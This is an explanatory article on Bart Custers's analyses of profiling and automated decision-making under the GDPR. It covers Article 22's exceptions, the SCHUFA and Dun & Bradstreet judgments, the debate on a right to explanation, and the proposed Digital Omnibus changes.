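# Bart Custers on automated decision-making and Article 22 of the GDPR

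## Profiling, automated decisions and the GDPR rules on them

Bart Custers is Professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden University in the Netherlands and heads eLaw, the university's centre for law and digital technologies. He has a background in law and physics, according to Leiden University's staff page *Bart Custers*. Three co-authored texts contain most of his analysis of automated decisions under European data protection law. In the book chapter *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR*, Nišević, Sears, Fosch-Villaronga and Custers (2022) examine when the law permits such decisions. In *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) study what people can find out about them. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) ask which rights extend to data that organisations generate, rather than collect, about people.

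The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the GDPR, that person is called the data subject, and the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller.

A bank's software might estimate an online loan applicant's risk of default from income, address and payment history, then reject the application if the risk is above a set level. The estimate is profiling, and the rejection is an automated decision. The GDPR has separate rules for the two.

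### Predicting and deciding

Nišević and colleagues make the same distinction. Profiling analyses or predicts a person's characteristics, and automated decision-making concerns what happens to the person afterwards. Either can occur alone. If a loan officer reads the bank's risk estimate, weighs it against other evidence and then decides, the bank has profiled the applicant without making an automated decision. A speed camera system that issues fines from a measured speed and a number plate makes automated decisions without predicting anything about the driver.

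Automated decision-making has a wider and a narrower sense. In the wider sense, which Nišević and colleagues take from computer science, a system turns input data into a score or choice that supports a decision, which a human may still make. The narrower sense, from Article 22 of the GDPR, covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. How much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 is disputed.

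Before the GDPR, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It listed performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples of what such processing might evaluate. The GDPR introduced profiling as a separate legal concept. As Nišević and colleagues point out, this extended data protection law to the evaluation of a person even where no decision follows.

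Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data that uses the data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, in particular to analyse or predict work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Custers's older definition, in *Predicting Data that People Refuse to Disclose* (2012), is "ascribing characteristics to individuals or groups of people".

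Nišević and colleagues say that the legal definition of profiling differs slightly from those of scholars, Custers among them. Custers's definition, unlike the one in Article 4(4), does not require automation, which affects what counts as profiling. Custers and Vrabec observe that people can also build profiles with traditional statistics, or by hand from observation, rules of thumb and stereotypes. A shop guard who follows customers of a certain appearance because of a hunch about who steals is profiling in Custers's sense but not under Article 4(4).

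Custers's definition of profiling also includes groups, whereas Article 4(4) requires personal data and an evaluation of a natural person. An organisation can often derive a group profile from anonymous data, which European data protection law does not cover. Custers suggested in 2012, when the older directive still applied, that controllers might prefer anonymous data for this reason. The legal definition therefore applies later than his, when someone uses the profile on an individual.

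### Four types of personal data

To locate that point, Custers and Vrabec sort personal data by how a controller comes to hold them, regardless of content. In their simplest example, a woman gives her date of birth to company A, so company A has obtained it directly. Company A then passes it on to company B, which has obtained it indirectly. If either company works out her age from the date, the age is inferred data, new data that a controller derives from data it already has. If she had typed her age into a form herself, the same number would have been directly obtained data.

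Directly obtained data include what people enter when they open an account and what phones, cameras and wearable devices record about them. Indirectly obtained data often come from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Custers and Vrabec cite the broker Acxiom, which claims to have around 11,000 data attributes and files on 2.5 billion people.

Some data, such as a person's life expectancy or probability of developing a particular disease, can only be inferred, because they come from statistics about many other people. Other inferences concern things a person knows but would rather keep private. Custers and Vrabec refer to research that predicted traits such as sexual orientation, religion and substance abuse from Facebook likes.

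The fourth type consists of the categories and profiles in which controllers place people. Custers and Vrabec describe two techniques for producing them. In classification, the controller defines the categories in advance and assigns people to them. In clustering, the groups emerge from the data. As an example of the result they give four kinds of Facebook user: relationship builders, window shoppers, town criers and selfies. (They credit the scheme to Facebook, although the headline of the news article they cite credits researchers.)

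Custers and Vrabec use the term "ascribed data" for both inferred data and categories or profiles. Controllers generate ascribed data, whereas they collect data obtained directly or indirectly. The distinction between generated and collected data is firm, but the one between inferences and profiles is less so, and Custers and Vrabec acknowledge that profiling is itself a form of inferring. They treat inferred data as single pieces of information and profiles as overall labels. However, a bank's note that someone is a "high-risk borrower" could be either.

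The GDPR contains no such scheme. Articles 13 and 14 distinguish direct from indirect collection, and Custers (2018) notes in *Profiling as inferred data* that the regulation never uses the term "inferred data". Which rights apply to ascribed data therefore depends on how one reads each article.

Those rights apply only to personal data. Custers and Vrabec illustrate this with a teenager called John. The statement that 55% of all teenagers are gamers is not personal data because it identifies nobody. Once a controller ascribes it to John, the controller holds new information about an identifiable person, namely that John has a 55% probability of being a gamer. The GDPR then applies, even though the controller has learned nothing about John except that he is a teenager.

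Data about a person is personal data even if it is inaccurate. If a database lists John as female, that entry is still John's personal data; otherwise the right to correct errors would have little point. However, a profile that a controller has not yet applied to anyone falls outside the GDPR, even if the controller intends to use it on thousands of people next week.

### Why profiles put people at risk

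A statement can be true of a group and false of one of its members. Custers and his co-authors discuss this by distinguishing distributive from non-distributive profiles, citing Anton Vedder's work from the 1990s. In a distributive profile, each characteristic holds for every member of the group as an individual. Custers and Vrabec mention, in another context, a database in which only adults have a driving licence. That pattern is distributive, since anyone in the database with a licence is an adult. In a non-distributive profile, the characteristic holds for the group, and for individuals only as members of it.

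The gaming statistic is non-distributive. In a group of 100 teenagers that matches it exactly, 55 play games and 45 do not, so the 55% figure describes the group rather than any one member. A controller makes no error by storing the figure as a probability, but if it treats all 100 as gamers, it is wrong about 45 of them.

Most profiles are open to this kind of error because, as Nišević and colleagues explain, they are usually based on samples and produce averages or probabilities. Custers accepted in 2012 that a group profile may be accurate enough for decision-making despite its false positives and false negatives. In one of his invented examples, people who drive white cars are found to cause fewer accidents on average. An insurer could profit from using this finding across thousands of policies, since the errors would tend to even out, but a careful driver with a black car would pay the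 higher premium every year.

According to Custers and Vrabec, people placed in the wrong category may miss a special offer, pay a higher price or even lose access to a product. People may also be unaware that the categories exist. Nišević and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that Amazon used, which marked women down because the company had hired few of them before. A CV lost points for mentioning the presidency of a women's chess club, while membership of a chess club counted in an applicant's favour.

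Leaving sensitive information out of the data does not reliably prevent discriminatory results. Custers argued in 2012 that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, can infer what people decline to disclose. For example, a job applicant's name or postcode may reveal an ethnic background the applicant did not state. He cites research in which analyses still produced discriminatory results after gender and ethnicity were removed from the data. He also describes a paradox in which people may volunteer information they wanted to keep private, because a prediction may be less accurate than their own answer and they want to avoid a decision based on a wrong one.

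Custers's 2018 essay is about inferences drawn from other inferences. For example, a data broker derives credit scores from people's incomes, and an insurer then buys both the income data and the scores to set premiums. Income therefore affects the premium twice, directly and through the score.

Suppose a person's credit score S depends on their income I, with S = cI, and their premium P depends on both, with P = aI + bS, where a, b and c are fixed weights. Then P = (a + bc)I. If the broker's record of the person's income is wrong by an amount d, the premium shifts by (a + bc)d. The error contributes ad directly and bcd through the credit score.

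Whether this exaggerates the influence of income depends on how the insurer chose the weights. If it estimated a and b together from past claims, they will largely allow for the overlap between income and score, but if it set them separately, it may well count income twice. In either case, if the customer gets the insurer to correct the income figure but nobody recalculates the score, the old error remains in the term bcd.

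Custers calls such effects positive feedback loops, in which small errors grow each time the data are reused. The insurance example on its own amplifies errors but does not form a loop, because the premium does not feed back into income or the credit score. Custers and Vrabec give a better example from policing. If police mostly patrol neighbourhoods with ethnic minorities, their databases will fill with records of the people who live there. Software trained on those records identifies the same neighbourhoods as crime hot spots, so the police send more patrols, and the new data confirm the profile. Neither text measures how large the effect is in practice. Custers also sees a benefit in reusing inferred data, which can fill gaps in a dataset and help expose incorrect entries.

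### The main provisions

The GDPR addresses these risks largely by giving people rights they can invoke against controllers. Two recitals are also relevant. Recitals are paragraphs of the preamble that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

| Provision | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Article 13 | Obliges controllers that collect data from a person to tell that person who is processing the data, why, on what legal basis and for how long |
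| Article 14 | Imposes a similar duty where the data come from another source, with an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort |
| Article 15 | Lets people ask whether a controller processes their data, see the data and obtain a copy |
| Article 16 | Lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed |
| Article 17 | Lets people have data erased, for instance after they withdraw consent |
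| Article 18 | Lets people have the use of stored data restricted, for instance when they contest its accuracy |
| Article 20 | Lets people receive data they provided in a machine-readable format and take it to another controller |
| Article 21 | Lets people object to certain processing, including profiling in some circumstances |
| Article 22 | Protects people against solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
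| Recital 63 | Explains the purpose and limits of the right of access |
| Recital 71 | Gives examples of automated decisions and addresses safeguards and some risks of profiling |

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) require controllers to tell people when they use automated decision-making, including profiling, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for them. Controllers must provide this information unprompted under Articles 13 and 14, and on request under Article 15.

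Custers and Heijne regard the right of access as a condition for using the other rights, since people cannot judge whether data are correct without seeing them. Under Recital 63, the aim of access is to let people know about the processing and verify that it is lawful. They may, for example, see the diagnoses and examination results in their medical records. The recital also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, in particular the copyright in software, but this should not lead a controller to refuse all information.

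Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health information. Recital 71 gives as typical cases the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. It also mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not, and scholars disagree about whether people have a right to one.

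The text of the GDPR may soon change. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on a proposal to simplify the EU's data protection and privacy rules. According to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, on which the treatment of John's profile depends. The Council, the European Parliament and the European Commission still had to negotiate the proposal.

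## Article 22: which automated decisions it restricts and when it allows them

Paragraph 1 of Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Paragraph 2 lists the three exceptions (contract, law and explicit consent), paragraph 3 requires safeguards, and paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data.

Nišević and colleagues find paragraph 1 ambiguous on three points: how serious the effect must be, whether the paragraph prohibits automated decisions or only lets people refuse them, and how much a human can do before a decision stops being solely automated. Their chapter appeared before the Court of Justice of the EU first ruled on Article 22, in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). Lawyers usually call that ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. It confirmed the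 chapter's view that Article 22 is a prohibition, but also applied the article to credit scores that the chapter had placed outside it.

### Significant effects

A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights or duties. A speeding fine creates a duty to pay, and a building permit creates a right to build. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" is vaguer. Recital 71 gives online credit and recruitment as examples. Nišević and colleagues add decisions about a person's finances, health care, education and housing, though they wrongly attribute these examples to the recital as well. They find little guidance on how significant an effect must be to qualify.

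Their test case is software that guesses users' gender for marketing. For most people a wrong guess means an irrelevant advertisement, but for transgender people misgendering can damage self-esteem and increase the sense of stigma. Gender is not one of the special categories of data that the GDPR gives extra protection, so Article 22 would have to cover the harm through its general wording.

The same output can therefore be trivial for one user and serious for another. A controller could tell these users apart in advance only if it knew which of them were transgender, and it has little reason to collect that information. It is also doubtful whether a guess about gender is a decision. In SCHUFA the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score, but it found a significant effect because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A guess that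 only changes which advertisements someone sees has no comparable consequence.

Nišević and colleagues accept this uncertainty because it leaves room to decide case by case, and they expect the concept to develop over time. They think this may also prevent companies from "defining reality". They mention Perspective, a tool from the company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw first had to define "toxic", and the resulting tool would have silenced drag queens and other members of the LGBT community. But if cases are decided individually, a controller may not know whether it needs an exception until someone complains.

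### A prohibition or a right to refuse

Suppose a company rejects job applicants automatically and none of the three exceptions applies. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the company breaks the law with the first rejection, even if nobody complains. If it is a right that people must invoke, the company breaks the law only when it ignores an applicant's demand for a decision made without the software.

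Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain how the consequences for companies depend on whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right. If it is a prohibition, a regulator can fine a company whether or not the decision harmed anyone. If it is a right, companies may use automated decisions freely but must keep another procedure ready for people who object.

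Nišević and colleagues favour reading Article 22 as a prohibition because of its structure. Paragraphs 2 and 3 seem to authorise only automated decisions that meet their conditions, which implies that the law forbids the rest. The chapter also cites the Article 29 Working Party, the former advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, which read Article 22 as a general prohibition that protects people even if they take no action.

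Paragraph 4 points the same way. It restricts sensitive data only in "decisions referred to in paragraph 2", meaning those that fall under an exception. If controllers could also make automated decisions outside the exceptions until someone objected, Article 22 would restrict the use of health data where a person had agreed to a contract and leave it unrestricted where the person had agreed to nothing. (The GDPR's general rules on sensitive data would still apply.)

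Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that Article 22 gives people a right to object. Thouvenin and colleagues also conclude that people must invoke the right, while acknowledging that most scholars disagree. They rely mainly on the purpose of Article 22 and on its relationship to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. The most obvious argument for this view is that paragraph 1 uses the word "right" and Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject.

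The drafting history is less clear. The European Parliament's draft contained a right to object to profiling, but the final text does not use the word "object". Those who read Article 22 as a prohibition infer from this that people are protected without having to act. That inference is fairly weak, because the legislators kept the word "right". Thouvenin and colleagues found one Austrian and two Dutch courts that had called Article 22 a prohibition, but none had explained why.

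In SCHUFA the Court of Justice held that paragraph 1 "lays down a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. Like Nišević and colleagues, the Court reasoned that the GDPR authorises automated decisions only in the cases listed in paragraph 2. It did not discuss the arguments for the other reading. Its interpretation binds national courts, so those arguments now matter mainly to people who want to change the law. A prohibition also has the practical advantage of protecting people who cannot object because they do not know that software rejected them.

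### How much a human must do

Humans take part in every automated decision. Nišević and colleagues describe how people delegate the task to a system, supply it with data and may interpret or apply the result. Article 22 would therefore cover nothing if any such involvement were enough to avoid it. A controller could also avoid the article by having someone approve each decision without assessing it, if a purely formal check were enough.

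According to the chapter, Article 22 still covers a decision when the human involved has no substantive influence on it. But the chapter also says the article excludes any decision with "some level of direct human intervention", even if the person relies on a machine's output. These two statements leave many cases unclear. For example, an employee who reads every score and almost always follows it does intervene, but has little influence on the outcome.

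In support, the chapter cites a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which also concerned SCHUFA's credit scores but applied the rules that preceded the GDPR. The court held that the automated scoring only prepared the evidence and that a person made the decision to grant credit.

The 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

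The Court set three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found that calculating a credit score can by itself meet all three if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court thought that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would not have to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have that duty but would generally not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

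Suppose a credit agency gives a loan applicant 41 points out of 100, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 50, but a clerk at the bank makes the final decision. How Article 22 applies depends on what the clerk does.

| The clerk's role | On the 2022 chapter's reading | After SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms every refusal without opening the file | Article 22 covers the refusal, since the clerk has no real influence | Article 22 covers the agency's score, and probably the refusal too |
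| Reads each file but refuses almost everyone with a low score | Probably outside Article 22, since a human intervenes | Article 22 covers the agency's score |
| Weighs the score against payslips and an interview, and often approves people with low scores | Outside Article 22 | Probably outside, since the score does not determine the outcome |

The judgment makes the most difference in the middle case. The Court treated the earlier step, the agency's scoring, as the decision, so the agency now needs an exception under paragraph 2 even if the bank's clerk works carefully. The Court did not rule on how carefully a clerk must work.

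It is less certain that a score counts as a "decision" when the bank calculates it itself. The Court's broad reading of the term would still cover it, but the gap that concerned the Court is smaller because the bank can explain its own method. It is also unclear how strongly a third party must rely on a score. In SCHUFA, it was enough that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court set no minimum.

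Nišević and colleagues suggest gathering evidence on this through data protection impact assessments, the written analyses of risks that the GDPR already requires controllers to carry out for certain kinds of processing. An assessment could record how often a human intervenes and whether that changes the result. If the clerk reviewed 1,000 applicants with low scores and approved three, the refusal rate would be 99.7%, which resembles the facts in SCHUFA. If the clerk approved 300, the rate would be 70%, and the bank could argue more credibly that its staff make the decisions.

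Such figures need careful interpretation because one clerk may examine every file and still agree with an accurate score, while another may approve people at random. A controller must also make the assessment before it starts processing, when it has no record of interventions, so the proposal would work only if the assessment were updated regularly.

### Contracts

Paragraph 2 allows an automated decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller. Nišević and colleagues conclude from case law and regulators' guidance that the controller must show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal effectively. A bank with a few dozen applications a month would find this harder to show than a lender that handles thousands of small online loans a day.

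They object to the words "necessary for entering into" because these seem to let a company profile people and make decisions about them before any contract exists. But a credit check has to come before a loan, so if the exception covered only existing contracts, lenders could not use it for loan applications.

A narrower solution would be to require that the person had applied first. Article 6, which lists the general grounds for processing personal data, already does this. It permits processing before a contract where it is necessary to take steps "at the request of the data subject", wording that Article 22 does not include.

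The chapter also notes that national contract law, not the GDPR, governs the form of these contracts and how people can end them. Companies usually write the terms alone, and customers often lack the knowledge or bargaining power to change them.

### EU and national law

Under Article 22(2), EU or national law may authorise automated decisions if it also provides suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples. A credit agency such as SCHUFA usually has no contract with the people it scores, and the Wiesbaden court looked to national law for an exception. Law enforcement and national security have separate rules, so Article 22 does not govern predictive policing.

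Nišević and colleagues found it unclear how much freedom this exception gives member states. The Court of Justice has since set some limits. National law must require appropriate statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention and challenge the decision, rights that paragraph 3 expressly guarantees only under the contract and consent exceptions.

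The processing must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and have a legal ground under Article 6. If that ground is a company's legitimate interests, a member state cannot fix in advance how those interests weigh against the person's rights. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law qualified, because it regulated the use of credit scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. If the German provision did not qualify, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would be in breach of Article 22.

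### Explicit consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent to automated decisions must also be explicit, which requires an express statement such as a signed document or a completed electronic form. Controllers must ask for it separately from consent to other uses of the data. For example, someone who accepts cookies has not agreed to automated decisions based on the resulting profile.

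Consent is not freely given if refusing it puts people at a disadvantage. A bank that relied on consent would therefore have to offer a comparable human assessment to applicants who declined the automated one.

Nišević and colleagues doubt that these formal requirements protect people well. People face so many requests for consent that they often overlook the information provided, and automated decisions are especially hard to explain. People may also reveal more than they realise. For example, a photograph on Instagram comes with data about when the user uploaded it and who liked or shared it.

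Withdrawing consent has limited effect too. The controller does not have to erase all the data immediately, since erasure requires a separate request and has its own exceptions. By then the controller may have passed the data to others or used them to train a model, and removing the data's influence from the model is difficult.

Even if a person refuses consent, a company can predict their characteristics from data about people who agreed. Article 22 still prohibits the company from using the prediction for a significant automated decision unless another exception applies. The weakness is therefore more in people's control over what companies know about them than in their protection against the decisions.

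Consent is also hard to distinguish from a contract, because a contract requires agreement too. Nišević and colleagues observe that on paper the only difference may be the controller's countersignature. The legal consequences differ considerably, because people can withdraw consent but remain bound by a contract until its terms or national law let them end it. The necessity test separates the two more clearly than the paperwork does. Even with a signed contract, the contract exception can cover a decision only if the contract requires automation, and a clause in the general terms is not separate, explicit consent.

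### Safeguards and sensitive data

Paragraph 3 lets people contest a decision based on a contract or consent, but it does not expressly require a human to handle the challenge. Nišević and colleagues think a human should review the decision if the person asks. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children, but Article 22 itself does not include this restriction.

Paragraph 4 is stricter for special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. A controller may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases it must provide suitable safeguards. An insurer could not use an applicant's medical history in an automated decision merely because the contract required it.

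### The proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a simplification proposal of November 2025, would also change Article 22. The Council took its position on the proposal in October 2026. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also describes a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

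Automated decisions would still have to meet the conditions in Article 22. The more important change may be to the necessity test, as a controller could automate a decision even where a human could have made it. A bank with enough staff to assess every application could then rely on the contract exception more easily.

AK Europa reports that the Commission would also allow access requests only for data protection purposes. This could affect a rejected applicant who wants her data mainly as evidence in a dispute with the bank.

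Member states have been less willing to change Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council appeared to have removed the amendment. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), dated 11 June, lists the changes to the GDPR in a later draft, and Article 22 is not among them. The list includes new criteria for judging when data subjects' requests are excessive. Some governments wanted to let controllers refuse a request if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive or abusive. The presidency objected that this would affect people's rights and conflict with recent case law.

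Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027 and that negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applied in December 2026.

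## Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation of an automated decision, such as a bank's software refusing a loan, but the safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include one. Recitals are not binding on their own, so a right to an explanation needs another basis. The main candidate is the duty in Articles 13, 14 and 15 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

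### The scholarly debate

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* for computer scientists two years before the GDPR applied. They expected the regulation to "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input data relate to the prediction, for example which factors matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. Explaining a prediction this way is feasible for a linear model, which adds up weighted factors, but much harder for a neural network.

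Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, rejected this claim. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. A credit agency can tell people in advance what kinds of data it uses and what the score is for, but it can usually explain which data and weights produced a person's score only after scoring them. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the binding articles require only the general explanation, and called this a "right to be informed". They also pointed out that an earlier draft of the GDPR had included an explanation of specific decisions, which suggested that legislators had dropped it on purpose.

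The drafting history is good evidence that Article 22(3) does not contain a right to an explanation. It is weaker evidence about Article 15, whose phrase "the logic involved" could mean the logic of the system or of one decision. Custers and Heijne add that people can request access at any time, including after a decision, when the controller can give much more concrete information than before it.

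Other scholars considered what people need the information for. According to Custers and Heijne, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that the information must make sense to a person without technical training and be enough for that person to exercise specific rights. They preferred a flexible standard to a fixed list. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a "right to legibility" and distinguished the architecture of an automated decision from its implementation.

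Custers and Heijne write that the alleged right appears not to exist, "at least not in a single, neat statutory provision". The phrase comes from Selbst and Powles, who nevertheless thought that the duty to provide meaningful information amounted to a right to explanation. Custers and Heijne take the same functional approach, so they differ from Selbst and Powles more on what to call the duty than on what it requires. Custers and Vrabec mention the right to explanation only briefly, calling it "a controversial interpretation".

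### Meaningful information about the logic

"Meaningful" can mean understandable or significant, and Custers and Heijne suspect that the legislators may have intended both. They note that the French and Dutch versions of the GDPR use words for "useful". For them, information is meaningful if it helps a person decide about using other rights. Information about consequences helps people decide whether to act, and information about the logic helps them decide how. For example, an applicant who learns that a low credit score will also affect her next loan has a reason to act. If she then learns that the score depends on a debt she has already repaid, she can ask the agency to correct its records instead of objecting to the scoring altogether.

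Source code fails this test because most people cannot read it. A notice that a company uses AI also fails, because it mainly raises further questions. Custers and Heijne compare the right amount of detail to the information that comes with a painkiller such as ibuprofen. Patients need to know what the medicine is for, how to take it, its limitations and its possible side effects, but most would learn little from the chemical formula.

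The comparison works better for explaining a system than for explaining a decision, because every patient gets the same leaflet, while a rejected applicant wants to know what happened in her own case. Custers and Heijne do not say clearly how much of the information about the logic must be specific to the individual. They expect it to consist mainly of "a description of the technologies used", which a controller could write once and send to everyone.

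Custers and Heijne think self-learning systems make the logic harder to describe. With fixed rules, a controller can list the inputs, say which count most and state the result. A self-learning system may treat the same input differently later, and its developers may not know why. The changing output is easier to handle, since a controller can keep a copy of the model that made the decision and test it again. But a large neural network is difficult to explain even if it never changes. Custers and Heijne mention research on explainable AI, which aims to make results understandable to people, but doubt it will succeed for very advanced systems.

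### Significance and envisaged consequences

Article 15(1)(h) also requires information about "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing. The wording does not make clear whether this information must be "meaningful" too. Custers and Heijne argue that it must, because information without meaning would not help anyone exercise their rights.

They also notice that "envisaged" applies to the consequences but not to the significance, as if controllers always knew the significance in advance. They propose that controllers describe both to the best of their knowledge. They consider whether "significance" could instead refer to how large a part automation played in the decision, but reject this because the article is about the significance for the data subject and Article 22 already concerns fully automated decisions.

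They want controllers to set out at least the advantages and disadvantages for the person. They also recommend describing possible scenarios and rating risks as low, medium or high. Because the same system can affect people differently, they think this information should be personal where possible, though they accept that the burden may sometimes be disproportionate. The GDPR does not prescribe any of these formats. A bank could probably comply without scenarios if it clearly told the applicant what a low score would mean for her.

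### Partly automated decisions

Custers and Heijne argue that the duty to provide this information may extend to partly automated decisions. They infer that Article 15(1)(h) has a considerably lower threshold than Article 22 because it mentions "automated decision-making" without repeating the words "based solely on automated processing". They are concerned that a strict reading would rarely give anyone a right to the information, since people take part in most decisions at some point.

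The text does not support this well. The full phrase is "automated decision-making, including profiling, referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". The cross-reference already includes the condition that the decision be solely automated, so there was no need to repeat it.

A better argument for their reading is that controllers must explain the logic "at least in those cases". This wording shows that the legislators thought an explanation might be appropriate in other cases, but it sets only a minimum and does not specify what those cases are. If the duty covered every partly automated decision, the reference to Article 22 would have little purpose. Custers and Vrabec are more cautious on this point, saying only that controllers should "preferably" provide the information for other types of processing.

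This question matters less in practice since the SCHUFA judgment, because a credit score can now count as a solely automated decision even if a bank employee acts on it. It still matters for an applicant whose bank actually weighs the score against other evidence. She can ask for her personal data, but Article 15(1)(h) probably does not entitle her to an explanation of how the software worked.

### Trade secrets

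A company that explains its scoring method may give competitors valuable information. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Recital 63 of the GDPR limits the right of access in order to protect such secrets, but does not let a controller withhold all information.

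Article 15(4) contains a similar limit, but its wording covers only the right to a copy of one's data. The limit on information about the logic therefore depends largely on Recital 63. This weakens any argument that dismisses the explanation in Recital 71 simply because recitals are not binding, since a company that uses Recital 63 to protect its formula is also relying on a recital.

Custers and Vrabec explain that even individual results can threaten a trade secret, because outsiders may be able to reconstruct the method from them. Suppose an agency calculates a score S from n factors with the formula S = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a fact about the person and each w is a secret number. A competitor that knew the factors could work out all n + 1 secret numbers from the exact data and scores of n + 1 sufficiently different people, or 21 people if there were 20 factors.

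Custers and Vrabec suggest that controllers release aggregated or more general information. If the agency disclosed only whether a score was low, medium or high, reconstruction would take many more people and be less exact. But the applicant would also learn less about how close she came to approval.

Custers and Heijne propose that controllers who withhold information should say what they are withholding and why. They also consider treating trade secrets as a kind of "business privacy", so that a regulator could compare two similar interests. This would probably not help much, since a company's interest in its profits is not much like a person's interest in her private life.

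The hardest case Custers and Heijne describe is Hungary, where they say the civil code gives trade secrets absolute protection. The right of access is only relative, so in their view trade secrets would always prevail over it. They add that Hungary treats pricing as a trade secret, which could prevent customers from finding out why a shop charged them more than others. This account gives national law too much weight. The GDPR applies directly in Hungary, and Article 23 allows national restrictions only if they are necessary and proportionate. According to a recital in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, the directive also should not affect people's right of access to their data.

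### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice resolved much of this debate in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, delivered on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company refused to add to what it had already told her, citing trade secrets.

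In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken Article 15(1)(h). The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand her score. The score it sent her indicated very good credit. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the company had done enough, and she took the matter to the Vienna administrative court.

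That court appointed an expert to determine what CK needed. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

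In a non-binding opinion given before the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) argued that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". He thought they should be able to verify that the stated method led to the result, but that controllers did not have to disclose their algorithms.

The Court of Justice agreed that the right exists and covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision under Article 22(3) if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15. The judgment supersedes Wachter and colleagues' view that people are entitled only to a general account of the system, and Custers and Heijne's doubt that the right exists. It also resolves most of the controversy that Custers and Vrabec mentioned,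 although no article of the GDPR is titled "right to explanation".

The Court's reasoning nevertheless supports most of Custers and Heijne's approach. Like them, the Court compared language versions of the GDPR and concluded that the information must be both intelligible and useful. A controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

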